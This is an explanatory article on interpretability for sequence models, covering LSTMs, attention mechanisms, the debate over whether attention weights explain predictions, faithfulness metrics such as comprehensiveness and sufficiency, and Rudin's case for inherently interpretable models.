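# Post-hoc and inherent interpretability for deep sequence models, and whether attention weights explain predictions

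## How sequence models use attention, and why it came to be read as an explanation

Interpretability research studies how people can understand why a trained machine learning model gave a particular output. A deep neural network computes its output from a very large set of learned numbers, and nobody can read a reason directly from them. Some researchers therefore use a separate procedure to compute an explanation after training, which is called post-hoc interpretability. Others design inherently interpretable models, in which part of the model's own computation serves as the explanation. Attention, a component of many networks that process text, gives every position in the input a weight. For some years these weights seemed to provide a built-in explanation, and researchers displayed them to show which parts of the input had mattered to the prediction. Since 2019, researchers have disputed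 whether the weights show this accurately.

A deep sequence model is a neural network that takes an ordered series of items, such as the words of a film review, the entries in a patient's record or the readings of a sensor, and returns a prediction. The prediction may be a label, a number or another sequence, as in translation. Each unit of the input is called a token, and is usually a word or part of a word. The order of the tokens can carry most of the meaning. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) gives the example of "Scientist killed by raging virus" and "Virus killed by raging scientist", which contain the same words.

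### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and bidirectional encoders

A neural network computes with numbers, so each token must first be converted into a vector. The simplest method is one-hot encoding, which represents each token as a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at that token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by a learned embedding matrix produces a much shorter vector of real numbers, and tokens with similar meanings can have vectors that are close together.

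A recurrent network processes these vectors one at a time and carries a running record, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If $x_t$ is the vector of the token at position $t$, the simplest version computes

$$h_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $W_x$, $W_h$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ is a squashing function that keeps the values within bounds. The same weights apply at every step, so one network can handle a sequence of any length. The state at position 3 depends on token 3 and on the state at position 2, which in turn depends on token 2 and on everything before it. There is thus one hidden state per token, but the state at a position is not a representation of that token alone. Much of the later argument about attention turns on this.

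Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences. Training adjusts the weights by sending an error signal backwards from the output, and the signal is multiplied by a similar factor at every step. With a factor of 0.9, about half a percent of the signal is left after fifty steps; with a factor above 1, it grows exponentially. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, analysed this problem and proposed the LSTM as a remedy. Its core is a memory cell that connects to itself with a fixed weight of 1, so the error signal can cross many steps without shrinking or growing. In their experiments, the network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

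Gates control what goes into and out of the cell. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the current token and the previous hidden state, and it multiplies some other quantity: 0 blocks the flow and 1 lets all of it through. Write $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ for the input, forget and output gates, $g_t$ for the candidate new content and $\odot$ for multiplication element by element. The memory $s_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$ are then

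$$s_t = f_t \odot s_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(s_t).$$

The forget gate, which lets the network clear its own memory, was added to the 1997 design in 2000. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant significantly improved on the standard design, and the forget gate and the output activation function were its most critical parts.

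An LSTM that runs from left to right has no information about later positions in the sequence. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, adds another LSTM that runs from right to left and joins the two states at each position into one longer vector. Every hidden state can then carry information from both sides, and in principle from the whole text. The encoder needs the complete sequence, so it suits a finished review better than a live sensor feed.

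### Attention as soft alignment in translation

Attention entered sequence models through machine translation. In the neural translation systems of 2014, an encoder compressed the source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector word by word. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) conjectured that the single vector was a bottleneck, since a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

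Their alternative keeps all the hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$ of a bidirectional encoder and computes a fresh summary of them for each word of the translation. A small network first scores how well the state at source position $j$ fits the decoder's current state $s_{i-1}$ (here a state of the decoder, not an LSTM memory):

$$e_{ij} = v^\top \tanh(W s_{i-1} + U h_j).$$

This is additive attention, and $v$, $W$ and $U$ are learned along with the rest of the model. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights give an average:

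$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j.$$

The exponential makes every score positive and the division makes the results sum to 1, so $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of the summary $c_i$ that comes from position $j$. The decoder uses $c_i$ to choose the next word. No human supplies the alignment between the two sentences. The model is trained only to translate correctly, and it learns whatever weights help it do so.

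Attention improved translation scores by a large margin. The scores used BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. On English-to-French news text, models trained on sentences of up to 50 words scored 26.75 with attention and 17.82 without it. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.50, which was still higher than the score of the model trained on sentences of up to 50 words without attention.

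Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, popularised a cheaper way to compute the scores. In their vocabulary a query (above, the decoder's state) meets a set of keys (the states to score), and the weights then average a set of values (often the same states again). Scaled dot-product attention takes the dot product of query and key and divides by the square root of their length $d$:

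$$e_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The division keeps the scores from growing with the number of components in the vectors. If the components of $q$ and $k_j$ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$. For vectors with 64 components, a typical score would then be around 8 in magnitude, large enough to push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and learning stalls. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ brings the typical magnitude back to about 1.

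### The standard attention classifier

The dispute over attention as explanation began with a simpler machine than a translator. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set out its general form, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, used the same design in their reply, and Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, drew it as the typical model of the debate. An embedding turns the tokens into vectors. A single-layer BiLSTM turns those into hidden states $h_1, \dots, h_n$. One attention layer, usually additive, averages the states into one vector, and a linear output layer turns that vector into a prediction:

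$$\hat{y} = \sigma(\theta \cdot c), \qquad c = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t.$$

Here $\theta$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. The query depends on the task. When the model answers a question about a passage, the query is the encoded question. When the input is only a film review, there is nothing to compare the states with, so the formula either uses the same learned query vector for every review or omits the query.

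Because the output layer is linear, the order of the operations does not matter. Scoring the average gives the same number as averaging the scores:

$$\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \, (\theta \cdot h_t).$$

Each hidden state therefore has its own output score, $\theta \cdot h_t$, which is positive if the state favours the positive class and negative if it counts against it. With two classes, each score is a single number, and the attention layer only takes a weighted average of these scores. There are about 179 of them for an average review in the IMDb film dataset that both 2019 papers used.

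Suppose a model reads the three-token review "a dull film", and its attention layer produces raw scores of 0, 1.79 and 1.10 for the three positions. Their exponentials are about 1, 6 and 3, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Suppose also that the output scores of the three hidden states are 0.5, −2 and −0.5.

| Token | Attention weight | Output score of the state | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
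| a | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| dull | 0.6 | −2 | −1.20 |
| film | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.15 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | −1.30 |

The logistic function of −1.30 is $1/(1 + e^{1.30})$, or about 0.21, so the model gives the review a 21 percent probability of being positive and classifies it as negative. An attention map of the review would colour "dull" strongly, "film" faintly and "a" hardly at all, and most people would accept that picture at once.

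The transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced and today's large language models use, has no recurrent network. Each position has its own query and draws directly on other positions. The model has many layers, each with several attention heads (separate attention computations) running in parallel. The original encoder had six layers of eight heads, so it produced 48 sets of weights for one input, where the BiLSTM classifier produces one. Attention itself does not depend on word order, so the model adds a position signal to each embedding. The transformer also has no gates to keep the error signal from vanishing; *Machine Learning* (2025) describes the residual connections, which add each module's input to its output, as their replacement.

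### From alignment maps to explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues printed the first of these maps themselves. Each was a grid with English words along one side and French words along the other, and brighter cells showed higher weights. Most of the bright cells lay along the diagonal, since the two languages mostly keep the same word order. The exceptions made linguistic sense. For "European Economic Area", where French puts the noun first, the weight for "zone" fell on "Area", two words further on, and the weights for the next two French words moved back one word at a time. For "the man", translated as "l'homme", the weight for "l'" covered both English words, because the form of the French article depends on the noun that follows.

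When they defined the weight, they described it as the importance of an encoder state, and they stated that each state holds information about the whole sentence, with a focus on the words near its position. When they discussed the maps, they instead wrote about which positions in the source sentence "were considered more important". This shift did little harm in translation, because the maps were used to inspect an alignment, and anyone who knows both languages can check an alignment by eye.

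Claims about attention became stronger as it spread to other tasks. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) applied it to image captioning, with a 14-by-14 grid of image regions in place of source words. They interpreted a weight as the relative importance of a region and wrote that displaying the weights added "an extra layer of interpretability" to the output. They also showed maps for incorrect captions, including "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard", and suggested that such maps give an intuition of why the model erred. This is a causal claim, which is stronger than a claim of alignment. Their evidence was a set of examples in which the highly weighted regions agreed with human intuition. They mentioned in passing that the image areas feeding neighbouring grid cells overlap heavily, so a weight does not correspond to one sharply bounded patch.

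In *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, Yang and colleagues (2016) extended the practice to document classification. Their model has one attention layer over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and they visualised both to show that the model picked out informative words and sentences. Vaswani and colleagues listed interpretability as a side benefit of self-attention and pointed to heads whose weights appeared to follow the sentence's grammar. By 2016 Li and colleagues, whom Jain and Wallace quote, could write as a matter of course that "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". Jain and Wallace cite six papers from 2015 to 2018 that make such claims, and admit in a footnote that one of them had made a similar claim himself.

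There were decent reasons to read attention weights as explanations. The model already computes them, and there is one per token, so they are easy to show by colouring the text. A more principled reason, given by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues in *Is Attention Explanation?*, is that the weights connect the input to the rest of the network and are trained to serve the task. They take part in the prediction, unlike an explanation that a separate program produces afterwards. In the toy review, for example, the 0.6 on "dull" multiplies the −2.

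Attention maps for translation could be checked against reference alignments, but a review classifier has a single output and no reference alignment. When its map highlights "dull", people approve because they would have picked the same word, but their approval doesn't test how the network arrived at 0.21. The arithmetic guarantees only that 60 percent of the averaged vector comes from the hidden state at the position of "dull", while the map presents that share as belonging to the word itself. The state at "film" may have its negative score of −0.5 only because the forward LSTM carried "dull" into it, in which case the 0.3 on "film" is partly a weight on "dull".

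Jain and Wallace stated the assumption behind reading attention as an explanation, which is that the inputs with high attention weights are responsible for the output. As far as they knew, nobody had formally tested this assumption.

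## What makes an explanation faithful

Testing whether attention weights explain a prediction requires a standard for a good explanation. Interpretability researchers use two standards that are easy to confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should evaluate the two separately, since an explanation can have either property without the other.

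### Plausible without being faithful, and the reverse

If a developer trains a text generator on human-written explanations and attaches it to a classifier, the generated explanations will read well because they imitate human writing, but nothing guarantees that they match the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation of how the model reached it. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge will act on the explanation.

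An explanation can also be faithful even though readers find it absurd. If a review classifier has learned to rely on exclamation marks, for example, an accurate map of its reasoning will highlight them.

A subtler example comes from models that first select a rationale (a subset of the input tokens) and then predict from those tokens alone. Researchers usually count such rationales as faithful because the predicting component receives nothing else. But in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out that the selecting component could make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of words, for instance by choosing words near the start of a review for "positive" and near the end for "negative". They trained separate classifiers to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDb reviews, where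 chance is 50 percent, the classifiers guessed correctly 69 percent of the time for one model and 54 percent for another. This doesn't prove that the models used such a code, but nothing in their design prevented it. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that a faithful explanation must also convey its information in the way its readers expect.

Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful, so measuring those decisions does not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and distrust the odd ones, so they do better with the system than without it, even though the highlights give no true information about which tokens the model relied on. A real system could not do this perfectly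 without knowing the right answers, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users to some extent.

Jacovi and Goldberg advised against using human ratings or human-annotated answers to test faithfulness, because people could judge whether an explanation matched the model only if they already understood the model, and because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Cynthia Rudin has argued that inherently interpretable models are the more faithful choice, but Jacovi and Goldberg wanted the same tests applied to models whose designers call them inherently interpretable.

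### Three assumptions behind the tests

Nobody has a record of a network's true reasoning to compare an explanation with, so every test of faithfulness relies on an assumption about how the network's behaviour reflects its reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use and found three such assumptions, which they described without endorsing.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. If it holds, researchers can refute an explanation method by finding two models that make the same predictions but receive different explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments with alternative attention maps rely on this. When an explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, the assumption also supports a measure called fidelity, which is how often the small model's output matches the original's.

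Two models can reach the same answer by different reasoning, which is a problem for the model assumption that models with the same predictions reason the same way. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) built pairs of language models that differ in this way. For example, they edited one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Asked whether Paris is the capital of France, both should answer no, for different reasons. An explanation method should report this difference, but a test based on the model assumption would penalize it for doing so. The two copies would disagree on other questions, so a defender could restrict the assumption to models that agree on every possible input. Even that version is false for computer programs in general, since two sorting algorithms can always return identical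 lists while using different steps.

The prediction assumption is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Researchers can then change an input slightly, check that the output stays the same and see whether the explanation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg placed Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention maps under this heading because it compares different explanations of nearly the same decision on one input. However, a slight change is hard to define in text, since adding "not" changes one word and can reverse the meaning. A model can also make similar decisions for different reasons. If a reviewer calls a film dull and badly acted, a model may classify the review as negative because of "dull", but if that word is removed, it may do so because of "badly acted". A faithful explanation should change between the two versions.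 The test is also better at refuting a method than at confirming one, since confirmation would require checking a very large number of inputs.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. Every highlighted map depends on it, because a map assigns one number to each token. It also allows erasure tests, in which researchers delete the tokens with the highest importance scores and expect the output to change, or delete those with the lowest and expect it to stay the same. The assumption fails wherever words modify each other. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, give the example of a review containing "very little positive", in which "positive" by itself suggests the wrong sentiment.

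### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The most widely used erasure tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the evidence for each answer. Write $m(x)_j$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class $j$ on input $x$, and $r$ for the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j,$$

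where $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency measures how much it loses when only the rationale is left. Here a low score is good, which the name does not suggest.

The toy classifier called the review "a dull film" negative with probability 0.79. Suppose it gives the probabilities below for the shortened versions.

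| Rationale | Full text | Rationale removed | Rationale only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

"Dull" scores well on both measures, but the measures can disagree. In "a dull, tedious film", the word "dull" may be enough on its own to produce the prediction, yet deleting it may change the prediction little because "tedious" remains.

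Attention weights and gradients score every token but don't select a rationale, so DeYoung and colleagues took the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens in turn and averaged the results. They compared attention with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the input. Attention agreed better than LIME with the evidence people had marked in five of the seven datasets, but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness in all seven. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores. If comprehensiveness is a sound measure of faithfulness, attention was less faithful than LIME, though often more plausible.

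Whether deleting words is a sound test of faithfulness depends on how the model responds to incomplete text. If a model was trained on whole reviews, a review with 95 percent of its words missing is unlike anything in its training data. Bastings and Filippova note that the model's confidence may then fall because the input is unfamiliar rather than because an important word is missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this objection needed a better argument. They replied that, for a given trained model, replacing the words clearly caused the drop, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model.

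Their version of the objection is that a model learns nothing in training about kinds of input it never sees, so its outputs on them depend largely on chance factors such as its random starting weights. They imagine a model that has learned the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a special mask token that never occurred in the training data. Every importance score then depends on the model's response to the mask, so the scores partly reflect chance, although people expect them to reflect what the model has learned.

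As a remedy, Hase and colleagues added to each training batch a copy of every input with most of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on the reduced inputs rose by up to 22.9 points. Retraining also greatly changed the measured quality of explanations. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best rationales from a random search scored 55.8 points on comprehensiveness with ordinary models and 31.6 with the retrained ones. Much of the ordinary score therefore seems to come from the unfamiliarity of the inputs. However, as Hase and colleagues' own reply implies, the retrained model is a different model, so its explanations cannot show whether those of a model already in use are faithful.

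### What the disputants mean by explanation

Part of the disagreement over attention is about what "explanation" means. Jain and Wallace used the word to mean how responsible each input token is for the output. Bastings and Filippova find the same narrow meaning in the other early papers of the debate. They add that the intended user is usually a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility.

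Wiegreffe and Pinter also consider weaker meanings of explanation. One is partial transparency, in which a person understands what a single component does. Attention meets this standard almost automatically, since anyone can see how the layer weights the hidden states. Another is plausible reconstruction, like the reasons people give afterwards to justify something they did. By that standard, a second attention map with the same prediction does not refute the first, because more than one reconstruction can be plausible. Only human judges could decide whether a map is plausible, and Jain and Wallace had not consulted any. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that very different maps for the same prediction would be a real problem under the stricter meaning of responsibility.

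### Can attention be changed in isolation?

A fourth meaning is causal. Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) used it in *Why Attention is Not Explanation* to argue that experiments on attention were bound to fail. They drew on the philosopher James Woodward, who held that an explanation must answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Researchers answer such questions by changing one variable and observing another. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that other relevant causes stay fixed. For example, if A affects C both directly and through B, a researcher can isolate the direct effect only by changing A while holding B constant.

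They also argued that attention is one part of a larger system and depends on everything computed before it, so researchers cannot intervene surgically by changing attention while holding all other variables constant. They concluded that "by definition, attention is not explanation", and recommended looking for non-causal kinds of explanation, such as the mathematical ones that philosophers have studied in physics.

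The premise is doubtful. A neural network is a program, so a programmer can overwrite any number in it during a run. In the toy classifier, swapping the weights on "a" and "dull" (0.1 and 0.6) while leaving the hidden states and the output layer unchanged raises the sum of the products from −1.30 to −0.05, and the probability that the review is positive from 0.21 to 0.49. The swap directly changes only the attention weights. Because the weights must sum to 1, raising one requires lowering another, so the variable under test is the whole set of weights.

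Jain and Wallace intervened in this way when they replaced a trained model's attention weights and left the rest of the model unchanged. Grimsley and colleagues took the fact that different weights could produce the same output as a sign that attention was not the only factor. They are probably right, but this finding came from the intervention, so it gives no reason to think the intervention is impossible.

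Researchers can also hold attention fixed while changing the words. One of Huang and Chan's tests for large language models computes the attention weights from the original text, freezes them and removes information from the tokens. Another lets the model recompute its attention for the altered text. The first mainly measures the effect of what the tokens contain, while the second also includes the effect of the model redirecting its attention. Interventions on other internal parts are now routine. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* presents systematically varying a model's components as the way to isolate causes, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes selected concepts from a language model's internal state and measures how much the probability of its answer falls.

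Two objections remain to experiments that overwrite attention weights. First, Wiegreffe and Pinter object that a trained model computes these weights with parameters it learned together with all the others. Weights set by hand may be ones the model would never produce, so they may reveal little about how it normally works. Second, overwriting a weight tests the influence of a hidden state, which is not the same as the influence of the token at that position. These objections don't make attention non-explanatory by definition, because they concern what a given experiment can establish, and further experiments can address them.

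### Grading faithfulness by model, task and input

Jacovi and Goldberg thought that the field's standard for faithfulness was too strict. An explanation that a person can read is an approximation, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did, and anyone who looks for a counterexample to a method will eventually find one. They proposed that researchers instead ask how faithful a method is on particular tasks and inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or reliable for one group of similar inputs within a task. The aim would be to say when a method is "*sufficiently faithful* to be useful in practice".

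*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) formalizes this idea by defining the faithfulness of importance scores relative to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and the model must have been trained on the kind of altered input that the interventions produce. The training condition addresses the objection about mutilated texts, and the tolerance makes faithfulness a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

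It is still difficult to measure how faithful an explanation is. Huang and Chan examined a test that randomly blanks out tokens, keeping each one with a probability equal to its importance score. A method that gives high scores everywhere keeps more of the text and looks better for that reason alone. On IMDb reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version). Integrated gradients, an established method, kept about 18 words and got 0.089. Huang and Chan therefore rescaled the scores so that every method kept the same share of words. Random scores then came last on average for sufficiency in both models they tried. On comprehensiveness, some established methods still did no better than random, and most methods had an advantage only when the test kept more than half of the words.

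Zaman and Srivastava used their edited models to test the measures. These measures assess explanations in words, so the results apply to attention maps only by analogy. Each test pair contained one explanation that matched the edited model's reasoning and one that did not, and a good measure should rate the matching one higher. None of the seven measures beat chance (0.50) on all four tasks with both language models. One measure, which replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and checks whether the answer changes, rated the matching explanation higher in 82 percent of fact-checking pairs with one model and 28 percent with the other.

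Graded scores did much better than yes-or-no scores in the same experiments, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal. The support is weaker than it looks, because the experiments counted ties as failures and yes-or-no scores often tie.

Different measures also give conflicting results for individual cases. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures gave opposite results on 48 percent of the test examples from one set of common-sense questions, averaged over four models. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) states that no measure can serve as the reference while the model's true reasoning is unknown, and recommends using several. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis from November, still calls validating faithfulness an open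 problem.

For attention, the choice of intervention may matter more than the choice of measure. In the toy classifier, the weights and the output scores together predict exactly the effect of setting the hidden state at "dull" to zero just before the average. They may be poor predictors of the effect of deleting "dull" from the review, because the encoder then computes different hidden states for the remaining words. The same attention map can therefore be faithful to one intervention and unfaithful to the other.

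## Explaining afterwards or designing for interpretability: the distinction and the argument over it

A researcher who wants a faithful explanation can use a post-hoc method or an inherently interpretable model. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two by how the model is built. In the inherent approach, which the paper calls intrinsic, designers constrain the architecture so that the explanation is part of it. Post-hoc methods explain models trained without regard for explanation.

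Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the inherent approach as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Loss}(f, z_i) + C \cdot \text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are the training examples. Designers can also restrict $f$ to a particular form, such as a decision tree. Suppose the loss is the share of misclassified examples, the penalty is the number of leaves in the tree, and $C$ is 0.01. An extra leaf is then justified only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Most developers minimise only the loss, and a post-hoc method starts from the resulting model.

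Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished understanding how a model works, which he called transparency, from extracting other useful information from it after training. He described three senses of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it reaches a unique solution. In the toy review classifier, a reader can check the final weighted average by hand but cannot follow the BiLSTM that produces the hidden states.

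### Two other distinctions

Inherent and post-hoc explanations can each be global, covering a whole model, or local, covering a single prediction. People often confuse the two distinctions. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), for instance, places global interpretability under transparency and local interpretability under post-hoc methods.

| | One prediction | The whole model |
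|---|---|---|
| Inherent | The single rule that led a large rule set to refuse a loan | A list of three rules |
| Post-hoc | LIME's scores for the words of one review | A simple model fitted to all of a black box's outputs |

The loan example comes from *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). A bank's model might contain hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. Nobody could understand the whole set at once, but a rejected applicant needs to see only the rule that applied. Attention weights are also local, since the model computes new ones for every review.

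Another distinction is whether a method works on any model or only on certain kinds. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) finds both types among post-hoc methods. SHAP, for example, runs after training and uses a formula from game theory to divide a prediction among the input features. Its general version works on any model, while TreeSHAP works only on models built from decision trees. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha, 2022) keeps all three distinctions separate.

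### Where attention belongs

Researchers disagree about whether attention is intrinsically interpretable or a post-hoc explanation. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues class it as intrinsic, as did Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. Choudhary and colleagues also class it as inherently interpretable, though they add that the label needs checking. Kitada (2023), in *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms*, contrasts transparent design with post-hoc explanation and classes attention weights as post-hoc, along with gradients. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, instead sort methods by what users learn from them. They also group attention with gradients, and call attention perhaps the most widespread form of interpretability for sequences.

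The disagreement arises because the usual definitions of inherent interpretability combine a criterion about how a model works with one about why it was designed that way. Attention weights meet the first criterion, since the model uses them to compute its prediction. They meet the second less well, because Bahdanau and colleagues added attention to relieve a bottleneck in translation, and explanation was a secondary use.

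The answer also depends on what the weights are supposed to explain. They are an inherent and exact account of each hidden state's contribution to the average. Reading them as an account of which tokens mattered also requires assuming that each hidden state represents its own token. Standard training does nothing to enforce this, so that reading is better described as a post-hoc interpretation of an inherent quantity.

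If attention is classified as an inherent explanation of token importance, users may assume the design makes it faithful, whereas a post-hoc explanation needs evidence from the start. The classification also affects which approach the experiments since 2019 count against. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues use attention as a leading example of the intrinsic approach's failures, but under Kitada's classification the same results would count against post-hoc explanation. Someone who blames the design will change the encoder and retrain the model, while someone who blames the interpretation of the weights will keep the model and compute different scores.

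In computer vision, "attention map" can also mean a saliency map, which highlights influential pixels and does not require the network to have an attention layer. Rudin and colleagues use the term this way when they criticise attention maps as post-hoc, so their criticism does not settle whether attention weights are post-hoc or inherent explanations.

Post-hoc methods also work on models designed to be interpretable. They add little to a short linear formula, where the gradient for each input is its coefficient. Rudin and colleagues regard SHAP as unnecessary for interpretable models, since it is already clear which variables these models use and how. Post-hoc methods can add more to an attention classifier, because a gradient traced back to the tokens passes through the BiLSTM, which the attention weights leave out. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar suggested that agreement between an inherent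 and a post-hoc explanation could help to validate both. Disagreement is harder to interpret, since either explanation could be wrong. Because the same classifier can have both kinds of explanation, the terms "inherent" and "post-hoc" describe explanations better than they describe models.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She defined a black box as a model that is too complicated for people to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She reasoned that a separate explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, that such errors are unacceptable in high-stakes decisions, and that an interpretable model need not be less accurate.

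Rudin argued that separate explanations must be wrong, because an explanation that matched the original model everywhere would equal it, and nobody would then need the original. An explanation that is right for 90 percent of cases is wrong for the other 10 percent, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot rely on it. Matching the model's outputs would not be enough either, because the explanation could use different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replied that COMPAS might not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

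This reasoning works best against explanations that are themselves predictive models. An importance score is not meant to reproduce the model, so it can leave out most of the computation without being false. In the toy classifier, for example, it is exactly true that 60 percent of the average comes from the second hidden state. Rudin treats incompleteness as a separate fault, citing an image classifier whose saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Their similarity is a good reason to doubt that the maps are useful, but it does not show that every post-hoc explanation contains an error. If researchers could grade faithfulness by task and input, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose, users would have some idea which explanations to distrust.

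*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) states the premise about high stakes this way: "even one false negative or one false positive could be too many." Interpretable models make these errors too, so the premise needs the further claim that people catch or avoid more errors with an interpretable model. Rudin gives several reasons to think so. A judge who combines a risk score with other facts must know what the score already includes. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspected that many judges did not know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1 percent of the entries wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of the forms will contain at least one error. When a black box comes with a separate explanation model, people looking for a fault have two models to check.

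Imperfect explanations can still reveal errors. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She wrote that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. The need for an explanation may also arise only after deployment. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar point out that a court may have to establish why an existing model caused harm, which it cannot do by examining a better-designed replacement.

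Lipton raised a different concern about high-stakes uses. Doctors may trust transparent models sooner, but patients may be worse off if those models predict less well. The strength of this objection depends on whether making a model interpretable reduces its accuracy.

### Does the evidence on accuracy carry over to sequences?

Rudin's main evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy comes from tabular data. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but one entry, an interpretable model, performed just as well. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the algorithms differed in performance by at most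 1 percent on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by using the results to find and correct mistakes in the data, which an interpretable model made easier.

Rudin also offered a theoretical reason. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which statisticians call a Rashomon set. She hypothesized that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. Even if she is right, finding that model may be computationally hard.

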